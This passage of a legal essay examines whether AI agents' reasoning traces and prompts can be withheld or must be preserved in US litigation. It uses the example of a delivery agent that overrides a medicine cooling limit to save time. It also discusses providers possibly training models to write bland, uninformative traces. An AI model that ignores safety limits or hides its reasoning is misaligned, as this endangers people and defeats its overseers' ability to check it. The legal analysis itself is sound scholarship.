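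*Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas case from the day before, comes closer to the haulier's position. The ChatGPT user was a principal of a company that had its own lawyers. According to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), the judge held that his conversations were work product under a Texas rule that covers material a party prepares, but ordered the company to disclose the discovery materials and work product it had shared with ChatGPT. These are all trial court decisions, so other judges are free to disagree.

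The nearest precedents for questioning an agent are two copyright cases. In *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), brought by music publishers, a California judge held that lawyers' prompts and the resulting outputs were work product, according to the legal blog Inside Class Actions (2026). The judge followed *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which authors' lawyers had questioned ChatGPT to build their claim. The choice of prompts shows what the lawyers are trying to prove, and a reader can often guess the prompts from the outputs. In both cases the lawyers were questioning their opponent's model, which suggests that using a model doesn't by itself disclose the work to the company behind it.

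### When an expert relies on AI

Work-product protection is much weaker once a party offers the results as evidence. The ruling mentioned earlier, on an expert's prompts, comes from *Conservation Law Foundation v. Equilon*, formerly *v. Shell Oil*, a case about flood risks at a fuel terminal in New Haven. The foundation's expert witness was the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the oil companies' documents for relevant material, and she reviewed what it selected.

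In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the team's prompts as part of her method. The law firm Dechert thinks this was the first federal ruling of its kind. The foundation had relied on the parties' agreement about expert materials, but the agreement did not mention AI, and Arnold & Porter (2026) think this omission was enough to defeat the argument.

District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November. He added that the prompts were part of "the basis" for Oreskes's opinions, which Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i) requires an expert's report to disclose. Minerva26's timeline and the Donovan–Shell Archive's *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (2026), from a website critical of Shell, both date his decision to 20 November, which is probably when the court issued it. Minerva26's heading gives signing dates of 6 and 11 November. The foundation has until 18 December to comply.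 It is unclear how much it can disclose, because it told the companies in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts.

An expert's prompts can be revealing. Koebler (2026) reports that an expert witness used ChatGPT to write a report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The title, *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, comes from the witness's prompts.

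The Connecticut ruling doesn't undermine *Concord*. The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) notes that the May order did not decide whether lawyers' own prompts are work product. Judges treat a testifying expert differently because the other side needs to test the method behind the opinion. If the haulier's expert reruns the agent and testifies about the results, the clinic should be able to get the prompts and, by the same reasoning, any traces the expert relied on.

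### Why a trace differs from a prompt

In all of these cases a person chose the prompts, and the claim to protection rested largely on that person's thinking. Warner argued that Gilbarco was seeking her "internal mental impressions reformatted through software", and Patti quoted her with approval. By contrast, the reasoning of the haulier's agent was not a reformatted version of the dispatcher's thoughts, and the dispatcher may never have considered the cooling limit.

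Patti's description of AI as a tool therefore helps a user accused of waiver, because entering a secret into a tool, like writing it in a notebook, doesn't disclose it to anyone. But it weakens a company's claim that the agent's reasoning is opinion work product, because a tool has no legal opinions to protect. Nor is an AI agent the kind of "agent" that Rule 26(b)(3) lists among a party's representatives, since in law that word means a person or company with authority to act for another.

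A machine-written document can be work product, because the rule covers material prepared "for" a party as well as "by" one. Protection depends on why the party had it made. Minerva26 describes the AI rulings as based on who is at the keyboard and why. An agent may run with nobody at the keyboard, so a judge would have to ask who started it and for what purpose.

### Traces from ordinary work

The work product doctrine does not cover the agent's comparison of nine hours with six, because the agent made it to choose a route, before anyone expected a lawsuit. Even if the trace also contained the sentence "the clinic may sue if the medicines spoil", it would still be an ordinary business record, because the agent would have planned the delivery anyway. In *United States v. Adlman* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the doctrine does not cover documents that a company would have created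 in much the same form without any litigation.

Attorney-client privilege does not protect the trace either, because the agent was not communicating with a lawyer. The haulier cannot make the trace privileged by sending it to its lawyer after the accident. *Heppner* applies directly on that point, since Rakoff relied on the settled rule that giving an unprivileged document to counsel does not make it privileged.

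Part of an ordinary trace might still be privileged. Suppose the agent had found a lawyer's memo about liability for spoiled goods in the haulier's files and paraphrased it in its trace. The haulier could ask to black out that passage and produce the rest. The clinic would argue that the haulier waived the privilege by letting the provider's model read the memo. A business contract that forbids training and restricts staff access would put the haulier in a better position than Heppner, who had accepted consumer terms.

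### Agents that work for lawyers

If the haulier's law firm uses an agent to review the delivery records and draft a defence, it has a strong argument that the trace is protected as work product. The firm is using the agent because of the lawsuit, and work-product protection has long covered what a lawyer's assistants prepare. If Rakoff's comparison with *Kovel* is right, attorney-client privilege may also apply.

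The trace will often restate the lawyer's instructions, for example to look for signs that the clinic stored the medicines badly. Those passages reveal strategy and should count as opinion work product. A passage that adds up the hours in transit looks more like fact work product, which the clinic could obtain if it had no other way to get the figures. Spencer Fane expects lawyers to argue more often about which level of protection AI outputs deserve.

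A lawyer's agent can also cause harm. If it emailed a confidential file to the wrong person, for example, the trace would be evidence of how the leak happened. The judge could order the firm to produce the passages about the email and let it withhold the rest.

Giving an agent access to files can have legal consequences even when nobody uploads anything. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided on 2 December 2026, a defendant without a lawyer gave OpenAI's Codex access to Airbnb's confidential files on his own drive. The magistrate judge held that this counted as submitting the files to an AI tool (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). The defendant had broken the protective order because he had not first certified the required safeguards in writing. The ruling interprets one protective order and does not address waiver of privilege, but an opponent could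 make the same argument about a law firm's privileged folders.

### Tests that a lawyer orders

Suppose the haulier's lawyer had hired engineers before the accident to find out how often the agent exceeds cooling limits. The clinic would badly want the traces from those tests, because they could prove that the haulier knew about the fault.

Work product covers the test results only if the haulier ordered the tests because it expected litigation. A general worry that agents sometimes cause accidents isn't enough. A company that would have tested its software anyway can't protect the results by having a lawyer sign the contract. A federal court in Virginia reached a similar conclusion in 2020, when it ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. A law firm had directed the investigation, but the bank already had a contract with the security firm for that kind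 of work and would have wanted much the same report even without a lawsuit.

Attorney-client privilege does not require an expected lawsuit, so the lawyer might rely on *Kovel* instead and argue that the tests were needed for legal advice. That argument is plausible if the lawyer wanted to know whether the agent complied with a particular contract. It is less plausible if the engineers used the same results to decide whether the agent was ready for use, because then the haulier wanted the tests for engineering rather than legal advice.

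### Questioning the agent after an accident

The morning after the medicines spoil, an operations manager asks the agent why it chose the route. Two weeks later, the clinic threatens to sue. The haulier's lawyer then has an engineer question the agent again and rerun the order 200 times with small changes to see what makes it ignore the limit.

The manager's exchange is probably discoverable, since the manager's obvious aim was to stop the same thing happening to the next lorry. If the manager was instead collecting material for a defence, the text of Rule 26(b)(3) would protect the exchange, but Rakoff's reading of the rule would not. The lawyer's 200 runs are much more likely to be protected, because *Concord* supports treating both the questions and the outputs as work product, and the new traces are part of the outputs. The clinic can still demand the trace of the original delivery run.

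The clinic could challenge the protection by arguing that the agent's answers resemble a witness's recorded statement. In *Warner*, Patti also protected two reports from Gilbarco's internal investigations, but he first confirmed that the witnesses had given no written, recorded or verbatim statements. A lawyer's interview notes reflect the lawyer's choices about what to write down, whereas the log of an exchange with an agent contains every word. The clinic could therefore argue that the answers are fact work product at most. The haulier would reply that anyone who reads 200 answers can work out what its lawyer was testing. A judge might accept both points and order production of only the answers that reveal least about the lawyer's thinking.

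To get fact work product, the clinic would also have to show that it can't run equivalent tests itself. It may be able to do so if the provider has retired the model, or if the haulier has changed the agent's instructions or lost its saved state. The lawyer's runs would then be like a laboratory test that used up the only sample. If the engineer is a consultant who won't testify, another part of Rule 26 lets the clinic obtain the engineer's findings only in exceptional circumstances, and the loss of the original agent might well qualify.

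The haulier may also later blame the model and try to recover its losses from the provider that made it, which would have the lawyer's questions on its servers. The haulier can take some comfort from *Concord* and *Tremblay*, but a careful lawyer would still want a confidentiality agreement, or zero data retention, before asking the agent anything.

### Does this reward companies for involving lawyers?

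These rules give companies a reason to run their safety work through lawyers. Suppose two hauliers' agents each nearly spoil a delivery. At one company, engineers investigate and email the results to everyone who plans routes. The other waits until a customer threatens a claim, has its lawyer order the same tests, and shares the results with as few people as possible so that they look like legal work. If both are later sued over a worse accident, the more secretive company has less to hand over, but its engineers may also have learned less about the fault. The justices in *Hickman* wanted lawyers to keep writing things down, but the protection may discourage engineers from doing so.

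The usual reply is that the protection does not cover the underlying facts, and *Warner* illustrates this with human witnesses. Gilbarco withheld its investigation reports but gave Warner the names of everyone its lawyers had interviewed. She could have questioned them under oath but never did. The clinic can likewise demand the original trace, the tool-call log and the agent's settings, and it can ask the haulier's engineers what they changed after the accident.

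This reply is weaker when the witness is an agent. A person who has spoken to a company's lawyer can still testify, but nobody can put an AI agent under oath. The original trace may be gone after 30 days, and a rerun can produce different reasoning. Suppose the lawyer's tests found that the agent broke the limit in 37 of 200 runs. The haulier would argue that this figure is work product because it exists only because of the lawyer's tests. The agent's tendency to break the limit is an underlying fact, but the clinic cannot establish it without access to the agent.

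A judge can deal with much of this under Rule 34, which lets a party test or sample an opponent's electronic material as well as copy it. The haulier has no right to the provider's raw traces, but it controls its own settings and its account with the provider. The judge could let the haulier's lawyer withhold the 200 runs and order the haulier to give the clinic's expert supervised access to the same setup, if the provider still offers the model.

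## Should an AI's deliberation be privileged like that of officials, judges or juries?

The haulier or the provider could withhold the trace of the original delivery run from the clinic only under a privilege that doesn't depend on a lawyer's involvement. American law protects some decision-makers' deliberations for their own sake, and a company could argue that its agent was also deliberating when it compared nine hours with six. No existing privilege of this kind covers a private company's agent, so a court or legislature would have to create one, and the usual reasons for keeping deliberations secret apply poorly to a machine.

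### What the government can withhold

The deliberative process privilege belongs to the government, so the haulier can't claim it. It lets an agency withhold opinions, recommendations and drafts that preceded an official decision. It is mainly meant to protect candour, because officials who expect their doubts to be made public may keep them to themselves, and the agency may then decide badly.

Many of the leading cases arose under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to federal records, with some exemptions. Exemption 5 covers internal documents that someone suing the agency could not normally obtain, including those protected by the privilege. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), members of Congress wanted reports on a planned underground nuclear test in Alaska. The Supreme Court held that the exemption protects advice and opinion but generally not purely factual material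 that the agency can separate from them.

To qualify for the privilege, material must be predecisional (written before the decision) and deliberative (part of the give-and-take of reaching it). *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) concerned memos in which the labour board's general counsel told regional offices whether to bring cases. A memo explaining why an office should not bring a case ended the matter, so the Court treated it as a final opinion and ordered its release. The agency could withhold a memo telling an office to go ahead, because the board still had to hear the case.

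The Court applied the privilege broadly to drafts in *Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). Staff at two wildlife agencies had drafted opinions finding that a rule proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency would jeopardize protected species. Their superiors never adopted the drafts, and the EPA changed the rule. According to SCOTUSblog's *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club*, the Court held by seven votes to two that the privilege covered the drafts even if they were the agencies' last views on that proposal. The privilege depended on whether the agencies had treated the drafts as settled.

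If a judge applied these rules by analogy to the haulier's agent, the trace would be predecisional, because the agent wrote it before changing the route. But the most damaging lines, which give the length of the route and the limit of the cooling, are facts, and under *Mink* the haulier would probably have to produce them. It could withhold only the agent's judgments about those facts, such as a sentence concluding that the saving justified the risk. Even that sentence differs from the wildlife drafts, because nobody at the haulier had to approve it and the lorry left on the basis of it.

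### When need or misconduct outweighs secrecy

The privilege is also qualified, so a judge in a lawsuit can override it. The usual account comes from *In re Sealed Case*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1997. An independent counsel was investigating whether Mike Espy, President Clinton's agriculture secretary, had illegally accepted gifts. (A jury later acquitted him; see Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*, 2013.) A grand jury subpoenaed documents from the White House's own inquiry into Espy.

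Most of the opinion concerns a stronger privilege for presidential communications, but the court also described the ordinary privilege for contrast. Under the ordinary privilege, a judge weighs the relevance of the material, the availability of other evidence, the seriousness of the case, the government's role, and the risk of making officials timid in future. Courts routinely deny this privilege when there is reason to believe the documents may shed light on government misconduct.

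A FOIA requester can't rely on need in this way. The Department of Justice explains in its guide to the act that ignoring need stops people from using FOIA to get around the rules of discovery. An agency might therefore lawfully refuse a document to a newspaper and have to give the same document to someone it has injured. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, observes that litigants can often show need when their claim depends on an official's motives.

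This test would favor the clinic because the trace is relevant, no other record shows whether the agent had noticed the cooling limit when it chose the route, and disclosure can't make the agent timid. Even a court willing to extend the government's privilege to companies would therefore have good reason to order the trace disclosed.

### Judges, administrators and juries

Courts protect the mental processes of judges and senior administrators more strictly than they protect agency paperwork. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the Secretary of Agriculture's order capping their fees. Their lawyers questioned him in court about how he had reached his decision, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. The Supreme Court said the questioning should never have happened. Nobody could question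 a judge that way, and the justices thought administrators who decide cases deserved the same respect.

The rule in *Morgan* is easier to accept because such decision-makers usually explain themselves in public. A judge writes an opinion, and the losing side can appeal. The Supreme Court linked the rule to public explanation in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a challenge to a highway through a Memphis park. A challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith to question officials whose agency has made formal findings, but if it has made none, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision properly. The haulier's agent published no findings, and its trace may be the only explanation recorded at the time, so its case is closer to *Overton Park* than to *Morgan*.

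Jurors, by contrast, don't have to give reasons. When someone challenges a verdict, Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) generally bars jurors from testifying about what they said in the jury room or what influenced their votes. They may testify about outside influence, improper outside information, or a mistake in filling in the verdict form. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the Supreme Court added an exception for cases where a juror's clear statement indicates that they relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict. The bar is otherwise strict, and in *Tanner v. United States* (1987) the Court applied it to evidence that jurors had used alcohol and drugs during a trial.

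Rule 606(b) restricts evidence in court but doesn't impose secrecy, so jurors can usually talk to reporters after the trial. The rule protects jurors from harassment by the losing side and lets verdicts become final. Neither purpose applies to an AI's choice of delivery route, because nobody can harass a model and the clinic is suing to re-examine what the haulier's system did. Juries may decide without explanation because of their constitutional role, which a company doesn't acquire by automating its dispatch office.

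### How a federal judge can create a privilege

Federal Rule of Evidence 501 lets federal judges develop privileges "in the light of reason and experience". A new privilege must serve interests important enough to outweigh the loss of evidence.

A police officer's therapy notes met that test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The officer, Mary Lu Redmond, had attended about 50 counselling sessions after she shot and killed Ricky Allen. Allen's family sued and asked for the social worker's notes. Redmond and the social worker refused to hand them over, and the trial judge told the jury that it could presume the notes were unfavourable. The jury awarded the family $545,000. The Supreme Court held that the notes were privileged because therapy depends on trust and all 50 states already had some form of the privilege.

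The justices also argued that refusing the privilege would give courts little more evidence, because patients who feared disclosure would not make damaging admissions. The justices refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence against privacy case by case, because patients who can't predict whether a judge will protect their conversations can't rely on the privilege.

Six years earlier, in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court had unanimously refused to recognize a privilege for academic peer review. After the university denied her tenure, Rosalie Tung alleged discrimination and named five men it had treated better. The commission investigated her complaint and demanded the tenure files. The university warned that reviewers would stop writing frankly if outsiders could read their letters.

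The Court would not assume that most of them would. It noted that Congress had extended the discrimination laws to universities without creating such a privilege, and it expected writers, publishers, musicians and lawyers to ask for similar protection next. The university had also offered a letter giving its committee's reasons, but the commission replied that it could not tell whether a stated reason was a pretext without seeing the files behind it. The clinic could make much the same argument about a reasoning summary.

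A privilege for agents' reasoning traces looks much more like the one the university claimed than the one Redmond claimed. No consensus of states supports it, and it would cover the evidence most likely to show why something went wrong.

Rule 501 might not govern the clinic's case, because negligence is normally a matter of state law and a federal court hearing a state-law claim applies that state's privileges. Ifrah Law's *AI Conversations Feel Private* points out that a state-created AI privilege would therefore apply in some federal civil cases but not in federal criminal ones. A provider seeking protection would have to persuade one legislature after another. California's courts could not create the privilege themselves, because state law allows only statutes to do so.

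### The poor record of self-critical analysis

Companies have already tried to win a privilege for candid internal criticism. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a patient's estate sought the minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed their work. A federal judge in Washington refused to order their release, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another frankly if their remarks could be used in malpractice suits. Lawyers used the decision to argue for a general privilege of self-critical analysis, covering safety audits, hiring reviews and accident reports.

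Federal courts have mostly been unwilling to recognise a privilege for an organisation's critical reviews of itself. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of safety meetings his employer had held before his accident. The appeals court ordered the company to produce them, because companies have many reasons to hold routine safety reviews even if an opponent can read the minutes. In 2000 the same court said that it had never recognised the privilege. Legislatures have instead passed statutes protecting particular kinds of record, such as cockpit recordings and patient-safety reports.

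The delivery trace would be a weak candidate for privilege even in a court that accepted *Bredice*, because the agent was planning a route, not reviewing its own past conduct. A better candidate would be a report in which a second model examined a month of traces and listed the agent's mistakes. But *Dowling* also weighs against protecting that report, because the haulier would want it anyway to stop losing cargo.

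### Does a machine need secrecy to be candid?

A model might write differently if its instructions mentioned that lawyers would read its reasoning, but the people who write the instructions can leave that out. The model generates reasoning because this improves its results, and it will keep doing so with or without a privilege. The argument in *Jaffee* that the evidence would never exist without a privilege is therefore much weaker for a trace than for a confession to a therapist.

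The candour argument applies more strongly to the people who train the model, since experiments have found that penalising a model for the content of its traces can make them less informative. If hauliers keep losing money in court because of awkward sentences in traces, they will prefer models that don't write them, and the clinic would then get access to a trace with nothing useful in it.

The best argument for a privilege is that disclosure may lead providers to train agents to reason blandly, but this risk supports limits on training more directly. Secrecy is used to encourage candour in people because no court can order an official to write down her real doubts. Lawmakers can, however, regulate how a provider trains its agents. They could forbid providers from penalising reasoning for how it would look in court, and require training records that an inspector can check. A privilege would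 still let providers train for blandness, and would make it harder for outsiders to notice.

Such a limit would be difficult to enforce. A provider could train several versions of a model and release the one with the least damaging traces, without having penalised any sentence. Providers also have legitimate reasons to shape how a model reasons, such as keeping the text readable. If regulators can't distinguish these reasons from a wish to avoid damaging evidence, a privilege might be a tolerable second best, because it would remove one motive for making traces bland.

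A privilege would ease only the fear of lawsuits. Providers would still worry about leaks, regulators and customers, and most of the big American ones already hide raw reasoning from customers without any privilege. Nobody appears to have measured how much the fear of lawsuits adds to these pressures. The justices in the University of Pennsylvania case refused to accept, without good evidence, that disclosure would make reviewers timid. A judge should require at least as much evidence from a provider that predicts how disclosure would change its own behaviour.

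A qualified privilege, which a claimant could overcome by showing need, would give providers little of the certainty that the justices thought essential in *Jaffee*. People injured by an agent will often be able to show need, because the trace is often the only contemporaneous account of the agent's choice. Each claimant would also have to pay for another round of argument before seeing the trace.

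### When a government agency's own agent drafts the decision

The existing privilege might well apply when the government uses an agent. Suppose a federal agency's agent reads a farmer's grant application and recommends refusal, and an official considers the recommendation before signing the decision letter. A human assistant's memo making the same recommendation would normally qualify as predecisional and deliberative. In *Amara Emuwa v. DHS*, Katsas (2024) explained that the privilege protects the written recommendations of asylum officers, who interview applicants and advise whether to grant asylum.

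The media lawyer Steve Zansberg writes in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) that no court had published a decision on officials' exchanges with chatbots by September 2026. In response to requests, the Texas transportation department released many of its employees' conversations with ChatGPT, while Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's. Zansberg argues that the public should generally get both prompts and outputs when officials use chatbots for public business.

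The federal housing department has gone furthest in the other direction. Harper reports in *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy* that it withheld more than 100 documents about the use of AI to find regulations to change or abolish, and claimed the privilege for prompts and "deliberative AI input". Harper, who works for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, fears that agencies could hide almost any policy this way. FedScoop reports that the documents that did come out presented eliminating a rule as "the default case" for staff using the department's tool. If staff accepted the default, the tool's analysis may be the only deliberation that took place.

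A prompt may be harder to withhold than a trace. In *Welter v. Air Force*, a May 2026 case about a child abuse investigation, a federal judge let the Air Force withhold questions, advice and discussion but not superiors' orders to subordinates. Blutstein (2026) reports in *Court opinion issued May 6, 2026* that the judge reasoned that telling someone to deliberate is not itself deliberation. The prompt "Review these 40 rules and list the ones to abolish" looks like such an order, while the model's comparison of the rules looks more like the discussion that the judge protected. In ordinary litigation, roughly the reverse is true, because a lawyer's prompts have the better claim to protection.

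The strongest support for secrecy so far is *25-ORD-365* (2025), a decision by the Kentucky Attorney General. It allowed Louisville to withhold the ChatGPT histories of the mayor's office from a requester under an exemption for notes and preliminary drafts. The Attorney General compared employees' prompts to notes on a yellow pad, and reasoned that ChatGPT's replies were always drafts because city policy required a person to review them. *"Preliminary" by Policy?* (Brummett, 2026) advises other Kentucky agencies that want similar protection to require human review and to describe AI as a drafting aid.

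The Attorney General relied on Louisville's written policy, but an official who approves 300 recommendations in an afternoon hasn't meaningfully reviewed them, whatever the policy requires. The Attorney General also left open the possibility that an AI output could be an agency's final action, as when an agent refuses the farmer's grant with no official involved. The trace would still come before the decision, but if the agency gives no other reasons, a court could find that it has in effect adopted the agent's. Under *Sears*, an agency that expressly adopts a memo as the explanation for its decision can no longer withhold the memo as deliberation.

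In 2016, Congress amended FOIA so that an agency may withhold privileged material only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the privilege protects. In *Emuwa*, the appeals court accepted that releasing asylum officers' recommendations would cause such harm. An agency could make the same argument about an official's notes to an AI agent, since she might stop telling the agent her doubts. To withhold the agent's own reasoning, the agency would have to explain whose candour is at risk. It might answer that the trace repeats the official's doubts, but that would justify blacking out only those passages.

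A requester may also find that the agency has nothing to release. In August 2026, the National Archives told agencies in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that they have not necessarily "received" text that merely sits on an outside provider's platform. This could easily apply to a raw trace that never leaves the provider's servers. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use.

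### Users' chats are a different question

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege", arguing that people confide in chatbots much as they do in doctors, lawyers and therapists. The proposal would protect what a person tells the machine, but nobody had confided anything to the haulier's agent, which was working from an order, a map and a cooling specification.

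The case for privileging users' conversations with AI is stronger than the case for privileging reasoning traces, because fear of disclosure can stop a person from asking for help. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may ask a chatbot about an eviction or a criminal charge. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) reports that the government has repeatedly obtained, or tried to obtain, such exchanges to use against the people who wrote them. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) proposes protecting people who represent themselves by treating both their questions and the AI's answers as opinion work product.

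In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins opposes a general privilege. He argues that the established privileges protect human relationships in which the listener has an enforceable duty of secrecy, whereas a chatbot acting as a therapist has no licence to lose and no duty to warn. He expects that companies would pass sensitive documents through an AI system to claim protection for them, and thinks that a privilege would mainly shield providers from scrutiny. He would prefer laws that limit how long providers keep sensitive chats and what they may do with them, with judges controlling disclosure in the cases that need it.

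If legislatures created a privilege for users, it should belong to the user, as a patient's privilege belongs to the patient. A user harmed by a medical chatbot could then waive the privilege and demand the trace, and the provider could not object on the user's behalf. The case is harder when a user's agent injures someone else, for example by sending a false accusation to a neighbour's employer, because the trace might contain both the user's confidences and the agent's reasons for sending the message. A judge could read the trace privately and release the reasons with the confidences removed, though in some traces a single sentence will contain both.

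## Must traces be kept, and when is deleting them punishable?

The clinic can't read a deleted trace, even if no privilege protects it. American law imposes no general duty to keep reasoning traces, although regulations require some companies to keep particular records for set periods. A judge can punish a party for deleting a trace only if the party should have expected litigation at the time, and the harshest penalties require proof that it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A company can therefore delete most traces, but not the trace of a run that has just spoiled $400,000 of medicines, because it should expect a lawsuit over the loss.

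### Data that lasts six hours

The closest precedent on short-lived data is *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007). Film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find films to download, and wanted to know which files its users requested. The site did not log these requests, which stayed for at most six hours in its servers' RAM, the working memory that a computer constantly overwrites. The magistrate judge, Jacqueline Chooljian, ordered the operators to start saving the requests, with users' internet addresses masked. LLRX's *E-Discovery Update* (2007) called the order unprecedented.

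The operators objected that Rule 34 covers "stored" information, and that RAM holds data too briefly to count. Cooper (2007) upheld the order in *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell*, finding that the rule covers any medium from which someone can obtain information and that its drafters meant it to cover new technology. By that reasoning, a server stores a reasoning trace as soon as the model writes it, even if it erases the trace a minute later.

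But Cooper also answered critics who feared that every business would now have to save the contents of its RAM, writing that the decision placed no burden on anyone outside the case. The operators had to save the data only after a court order, and Chooljian had first weighed the burden on them, the relevance of the data and the lack of another way to get it. She also declined to punish the operators for failing to keep the data earlier. According to *Battering Ram* (2007), a blog post that appears to quote her order, the studios had never asked the operators to preserve data held only in RAM, and no earlier order required it.

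*Bunnell* therefore supports an order to start saving traces, but not a penalty for failing to save them before anyone asked. Such an order would be of little use to the clinic, because the delivery run is over and the order would capture only later runs.

In the Google Play Store litigation, a court penalized Google for failing to keep chats it already had a duty to preserve. Google's internal chat system deleted many one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless employees turned the history on. After the games company Epic sued in 2020, Google let several hundred employees decide which chats were relevant, although it could have turned the history on for all of them. In March 2023 a California judge, James Donato, found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats and had intended to subvert the discovery process. At the trial that December, which Epic won, he told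 jurors that they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google.

Google was punished for letting its chats delete automatically because it knew about the lawsuit and had a setting that would have saved them. TorrentSpy was not punished for automatic deletion, even though its data disappeared sooner than Google's.

### When the duty begins

*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a series of rulings in a sex discrimination case, is the usual authority on when the duty to preserve evidence begins. Laura Zubulake, who worked for the bank, filed a complaint with the federal employment commission in August 2001. Judge Shira Scheindlin held in 2003 that the bank's duty had begun four months earlier, because nearly everyone who worked with Zubulake already thought she might sue. Some of their emails about her were headed "attorney client privilege", although no lawyer had received them.

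From that point, a party must suspend routine deletion and issue a litigation hold, an instruction to keep whatever may be relevant. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* finds no court that has set a special standard for AI records. An internal warning that a claim is likely or a letter from the injured party can start the duty to preserve, but the mere possibility of a complaint does not.

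This date also matters to a company that claims work-product protection. If the haulier withholds its lawyer's tests of the agent on the ground that it was already expecting litigation in March, it will struggle to explain why it was still deleting the agent's logs in April.

Scheindlin imposed harsher remedies as more evidence of UBS's conduct emerged. In 2003 she found that UBS had lost backup tapes, but she refused to tell the jury to assume that the missing emails would have hurt UBS's case (an adverse inference), because Zubulake could not show that they would have helped her. She instead made UBS pay for further questioning of its witnesses. That questioning revealed that employees had deleted other emails after lawyers told them not to, and in 2004 Scheindlin approved an adverse inference. The jury awarded Zubulake $29.3 million the next year.

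### Rule 37(e) in order

Federal judges used to disagree about whether carelessly losing evidence could justify an adverse inference. Since 2015, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has allowed that penalty for lost electronic evidence only when the conduct was intentional. A judge applying the rule asks up to five questions.

| Question | What follows |
|---|---|
| Should the party have kept the data for this litigation? | If not, no remedy under the rule |
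| Did it lose the data by failing to take reasonable steps? | If not, no remedy under the rule |
| Can other discovery restore or replace the data? | If so, no remedy under the rule |
| Did the loss prejudice the opponent? | If so, measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice |
| Did the party intend to deprive the opponent of the data? | If so, an adverse inference, dismissal or default judgment |

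The first question concerns relevance as well as timing. The New York Times lost some of its staff's ChatExplorer conversations even though its lawyers had ordered a hold. According to Kilpatrick Townsend, the employee responsible thought the system kept the logs for a year, but it kept them for 90 days. Magistrate Judge Wang had found the logs irrelevant, so Rule 37(e) did not apply to their loss. A haulier that made the same mistake with its agent log could not argue that the log was irrelevant, because the clinic is suing over the agent's conduct.

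A company can take reasonable steps and still lose data, since the rule does not require perfection. Telling employees not to delete anything will rarely be enough for an AI agent, because the software does the deleting. K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026) advises companies to stop deletion and, where necessary, turn logging on. Most people would not expect a duty to preserve to include turning logging on, but it makes sense if the agent is still running and its later behaviour is relevant.

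A lost trace is hard to replace because a summary or a rerun may not contain the same passage. An encrypted copy on the haulier's own system would fully replace it if the provider still had the key. The haulier should therefore keep the encrypted reasoning from the day it expects a claim, even though nobody there can read it.

Prejudice depends on what the claimant is trying to prove. K&L Gates think judges may find it more readily when AI records are missing, because those records can show how a decision was made when the final documents do not. Losing the trace does the clinic little harm if it alleges only carelessness, but may defeat its claim if it alleges that the haulier's system had registered the danger. A judge who finds prejudice could let the clinic tell the jury about the deletion, forbid the haulier from arguing that the agent had overlooked the limit, or make the haulier pay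 for the clinic's extra work.

Intent is much harder to prove. The claimant only has to show that it is more likely than not, as a federal appeals court held in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), but people rarely admit in writing that they are deleting evidence to win a lawsuit. Judges usually infer intent from the circumstances, such as a deletion soon after a warning or a false account of what the system could save. If they find intent, they don't have to find prejudice separately, because the rule lets them assume that the lost data would have hurt the party that deleted it.

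The clinic may do better in a state court. New York courts, for example, can still allow an adverse inference for negligent destruction if the claimant shows that the evidence was relevant.

### Ordinary policies and sudden enthusiasm for them

Companies may delete records on a schedule even when one purpose is to keep them from future opponents. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), which arose from the collapse of the energy company Enron. In October 2001, as an investigation approached, managers at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, repeatedly reminded staff to follow the firm's document retention policy. One partner told staff at a training session that if they destroyed a document under the policy and "litigation is filed the next day, that's great". Staff shredded large quantities of paper until the firm received a subpoena in November.

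A jury convicted the firm of corruptly persuading its employees to destroy documents. The justices unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge's instructions let jurors convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong or had a particular official proceeding in mind. The justices also said that, in ordinary circumstances, a manager does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid retention policy.

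The decision interpreted only one criminal statute and did not change the civil duty to preserve evidence. Congress had already passed another criminal statute in 2002 that covers destroying records in contemplation of a federal investigation. A provider that deletes every trace after 30 days is following an ordinary policy, but if it shortens the period to two days in the week that its agent causes a serious accident, its conduct looks more like Andersen's in October 2001.

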